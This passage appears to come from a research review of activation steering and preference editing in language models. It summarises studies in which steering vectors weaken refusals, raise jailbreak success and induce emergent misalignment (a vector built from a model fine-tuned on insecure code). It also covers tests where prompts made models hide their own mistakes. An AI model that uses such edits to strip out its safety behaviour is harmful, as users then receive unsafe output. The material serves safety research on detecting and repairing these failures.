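*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven raised the average score of the target answers, but lowered it for between 29% and 43% of test examples. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was about half.

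Developers can partly predict from the training pairs whether a steering vector will be reliable. On 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions. Developers can check this by taking the cosine between each difference and the steering vector, without generating new text. In the earlier worked example with four pairs, the cosines with the mean difference are 0.32, 0.32, 0.71 and 0.71, an average of only 0.51, even though the better answer is clearer in all four pairs. But pairs in which the better answer is always longer would also score high, so a high score doesn't show that the vector represents the intended preference.

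The broadest test across models, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), covered methods related to preference vectors but not preference vectors themselves. It examined DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, and two methods that extract a task from examples in a prompt. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, while the original studies had used a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. A preference edit that works in two or three models might therefore do nothing in another.

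Published averages from the AlignEZ experiment on general preferences imply that GPT-4 scored the edited answer lower than the unedited one on roughly 27% of prompts with AlignEZ and 36% with CAA. The edits didn't cause all of these losses, because two answers from the same unedited model would also get different scores.

Fine-tuning also makes some answers worse. In the RLCD experiments, GPT-4 preferred the original model's answer in about 9% of helpfulness comparisons. RLCD's overall gain was much larger than AlignEZ's, which leaves fewer comparisons to lose. Still, trained weights can respond differently to different prompts, as in the burglar and baker example, so there is good reason to expect fewer reversals than with a fixed vector.

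### Weaker refusals

An earlier calculation showed that a preference direction computed mostly from harmless prompts can make a model less likely to refuse any request. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect. They paired 100 harmless instructions with refusing and compliant openings and used the contrast to make three chat models refuse less. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to zero, while the share of harmful answers to 400 harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%.

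This vector was the reverse of a refusal direction, so the result isn't very surprising. A second vector, which made models answer in the data format JSON, had nothing to do with refusal. It raised the share of valid JSON from Llama 2 7B Chat from 61% to 74%, and the share of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%. Both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally begins with words like "I'm sorry" but a JSON answer begins with a curly bracket.

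*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, steering towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely from 4% to 42%. Other vectors made models safer. When the requests used simple jailbreak templates, the effect of steering on the share of unsafe answers ranged from a fall of 50 percentage points to a rise of 57.

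The names of the traits predicted these effects poorly, but the directions of the vectors predicted them well in five of the six models. In those five, the cosine between a vector and the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vector changed safety under one type of attack. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. Judging from the published statistics, each fit seems to rest on only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

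Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues cite two studies that show it. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make models less safe even when developers train them to refuse. During DPO, the probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall, and the lost probability can go to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one.

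### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether editing hidden states can cause the same effect without changing the weights. The researchers gave the same coding requests to each model and to a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, averaged the difference between their hidden states, and added a multiple of this average to the original model's states. They then sent the edited model harmful requests unrelated to code. The table gives the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT, one of two test sets.

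| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The edited model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every row and on the second test set. Its answers also contained less stray code, which could make the problem harder to detect. But the edit was several times as large as the average shift from fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't at equal strength. With very strong edits, the measured rate of harmful answers fell back to zero, but only because the text broke down, with just 4 of 313 answers still coherent.

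These results concern vectors made from bad data. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the experiment doesn't show that all editing carries this risk. For preference edits, the most similar danger is a reversed sign. AlignEZ's pairs for red-teaming prompts include answers from a "malicious" assistant, and an edit with the wrong sign would move the model towards those answers.

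### Traits that come with "helpful"

A preference direction also carries any other trait that usually separates the better answers from the worse ones, such as length, confidence, flattery or formatting. Fine-tuning on the same pairs of answers picks up these traits too. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, an adapter trained on general preferences lowered its loss mainly by changing formatting.

Some side effects are harder to foresee. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that making a model joyful could make it more likely to accept false claims in a prompt, less careful with private information and more biased. Making it angry increased toxic language but made it less likely to leak private information.

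Developers can look for length in their pairs before building the edit. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the hidden states in pair $i$, and $\ell_i$ the better answer's length minus the worse one's. Ordinary regression then fits

$$d_i = a + \ell_i\, b + \text{error}.$$

The vector $b$ estimates how hidden states change with each unit of length, and $a$ estimates the difference between a better and a worse answer of equal length. In the version of the four-pair example where the better answer is three units longer in two pairs and equally long in the other two, the mean difference is (1, 1.5, 0), which contains more length than clarity. The regression gives $a = (1, 0, 0)$, which is clarity alone. This works only if the length difference varies enough between pairs. If every better answer were three units longer, the regression couldn't separate clarity from length.

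A second control tests whether a preference edit does more than lengthen answers. The developer makes another vector from pairs of equally good answers in which one is simply longer, and sets its strength so that it lengthens answers as much as the preference edit does. If people prefer the preference edit's answers to these, the edit has added something besides length; otherwise, length may explain the whole gain. The same test works for flattery, using pairs that give the same advice with and without a compliment, and for confidence or format. It would add little work to most studies.

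### Judges that disagree

A test with one model judge can't distinguish a better answer from one written in a style the judge favours. Using several judges helps expose this problem. When Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL without its regularisation loss, using Vicuna on the SHP dataset, its win rate was 5.4 points higher than RE-Control's with Llama 3.3 as the judge, but 3.3 points lower with GPT-5.1. With only one of these judges, they would have reported either an improvement or a decline.

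Whether editing beats fine-tuning can also depend on the judge, as it did in the comparison of Pref-CTRL with DPO for Hermes on HH-RLHF. Fine-tuning studies therefore have the same problem, as do comparisons between the two approaches, because the methods may produce different styles. Correcting for length removes only one source of bias. Agreement among several judges is better evidence, unless they share a bias.

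### Long conversations

Most of the tests described so far used a single question and answer, but in longer conversations an edit can fade or increasingly damage the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations with five target concepts. With CAA, the share of answers that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model began repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, and with the paper's editing method it fell from 93% to 80%.

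The repetition may occur because each new token receives its own edit and is also affected by earlier edits, through information kept in the attention cache. Answers generated with these edits also stay in the conversation, where the model can copy them.

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, studied ten-turn conversations about conflicts between values, such as independence and security. They steered the assistant towards one value while another language model, playing the user, argued for the same value or the opposite one. The table gives coherence out of 100, scored by a model judge, when both sides favoured the same value. The adaptive edit is weaker when the hidden state already points in the intended direction.

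| Model | Unedited | CAA towards independence | CAA towards security | Adaptive edit towards security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 87.7 | 25.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 91.0 | 28.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 84.2 |

CAA would have seemed harmless if tested in only one direction, even though steering in the other direction made it unusable in the two smaller models. Text can also break down when CAA steers a model towards a preference it already has. All three models leaned towards independence and towards concern for others over power, but the Llama models' text broke down when CAA steered them towards concern for others.

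System prompts kept the text fluent, but their effect often faded. Liscio and colleagues tracked this effect with a linear probe on the hidden states. In one condition, they prompted Qwen to favour independence while the user argued for security. The probe's score was 2.10 after the first answer and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second onwards. Over the ten turns, the score fell by an average of 1.96. It fell by 1.18 with the same user when the assistant had no instruction, so about 60% of the decline probably came from the conversation itself. The probe was only moderately accurate and was not checked against human judgements, so small changes in these scores mean little.

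When the assistant and user argued for opposite sides, the average score was on the side the model originally favoured in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of who argued for it. This suggests that a preference edit will last longer when it strengthens an existing tendency than when it opposes one. That is consistent with premise 1, but it limits what an edit can correct.

Training a steering method doesn't by itself prevent it from failing in long conversations. *DIAL* (2026) describes a steering method trained only on single answers. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, it scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked separately. A LoRA version trained on the same kind of data handled later turns even less well. Adding one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests raised the steering method's scores to between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, compared with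 0.75 at the tenth turn without this change. Fine-tuning can therefore fail in long conversations too, and training on such conversations may fix both methods.

Even a fluent, stable edit can have effects that appear only over weeks. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the relationship-seeking models reported more sadness when conversations ended, on average 6 points more on a 100-point scale. Sadness grew over the month, faster with the relationship-seeking models, while the feeling of being understood declined. The conversations had no measurable benefit for mental or social health.

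### Switching an edit off

Defenders of editing can reply that developers can switch an edit off, inspect it or limit it to some prompts. Setting the strength to zero does restore the original model exactly, because the edit never changed the weights. But developers can also undo fine-tuning by removing a LoRA adapter or, after full fine-tuning, going back to a saved copy of the model, so the advantage is mainly convenience.

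Switching off an edit mid-conversation doesn't remove the effects it has already had. Answers generated with the edit remain in the context, and the cache still holds information from edited states unless the server recomputes it. Any effect on the user also remains.

Developers also have to notice a failure before they can fix it. Repetition is easy to see, but a weakened refusal appears only when someone sends a harmful request. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend running safety tests with and without the edit before release, and again whenever the edit's vector, layer or strength changes.

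### Inspecting and repairing a vector

A steering vector is easier to examine than a change to billions of weights, and Li and colleagues' results suggest an obvious check: measure its overlap with the refusal direction and remove that part. In a later study, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that this repairs little of the damage. They instead learned which direction to remove. For a unit vector $r$, the repaired vector is

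$$v^* = v - (r\cdot v)\,r,$$

scaled back to its original length. Training chooses $r$ to restore refusals of harmful requests, under two constraints. The new vector must have nearly the same intended effect as the old one, and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No edit | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
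|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than their unedited versions and returned Llama close to its original level of safety. The tests included kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci hadn't used in training. This is good evidence that developers can repair a vector after making it, at least for the three behaviours tested (power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction). It also shows that inspecting a vector isn't enough, because the harmful part wasn't the direction researchers already knew about. The repair needs a training run and a set of harmful prompts, so the edit loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

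### Limiting where an edit applies

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) edited only the tokens that seem to need it. They trained a classifier to separate the hidden states of honest and dishonest answers, which gives a direction and a threshold $m$. If a token's component $\rho$ along that direction is below the threshold, one of their methods changes it to $2m - \rho$, which is the same distance above the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a component of −1 becomes 5, a component of 1.5 becomes 2.5, and a component of 3 stays as it is.

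In tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, system prompts told the models to hide their own mistakes or be dismissive of people in distress. The mirror method and a fixed vector both restored honesty over five turns and compassion over ten. The fixed vector caused much more repetition and lowered scores on three tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval with a correction for length. The mirror method preserved those abilities best.

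These edits can cause emergent misalignment, but they can also repair it when fine-tuning has caused it. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered Llama's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two threshold methods, using a direction found in the original model, raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%.

The thresholds sometimes selected the wrong tokens. On Llama, many states from neutral text lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the program edited them too. This reduced the model's general ability under one of the two methods, which moves every edited token to a fixed target. Setting a threshold would be harder for general preferences. Herbster and colleagues could define honesty by whether the model admitted a known mistake, but a threshold for "helpful" would have to suit a cooking question, a request for comfort and a request for dangerous instructions.
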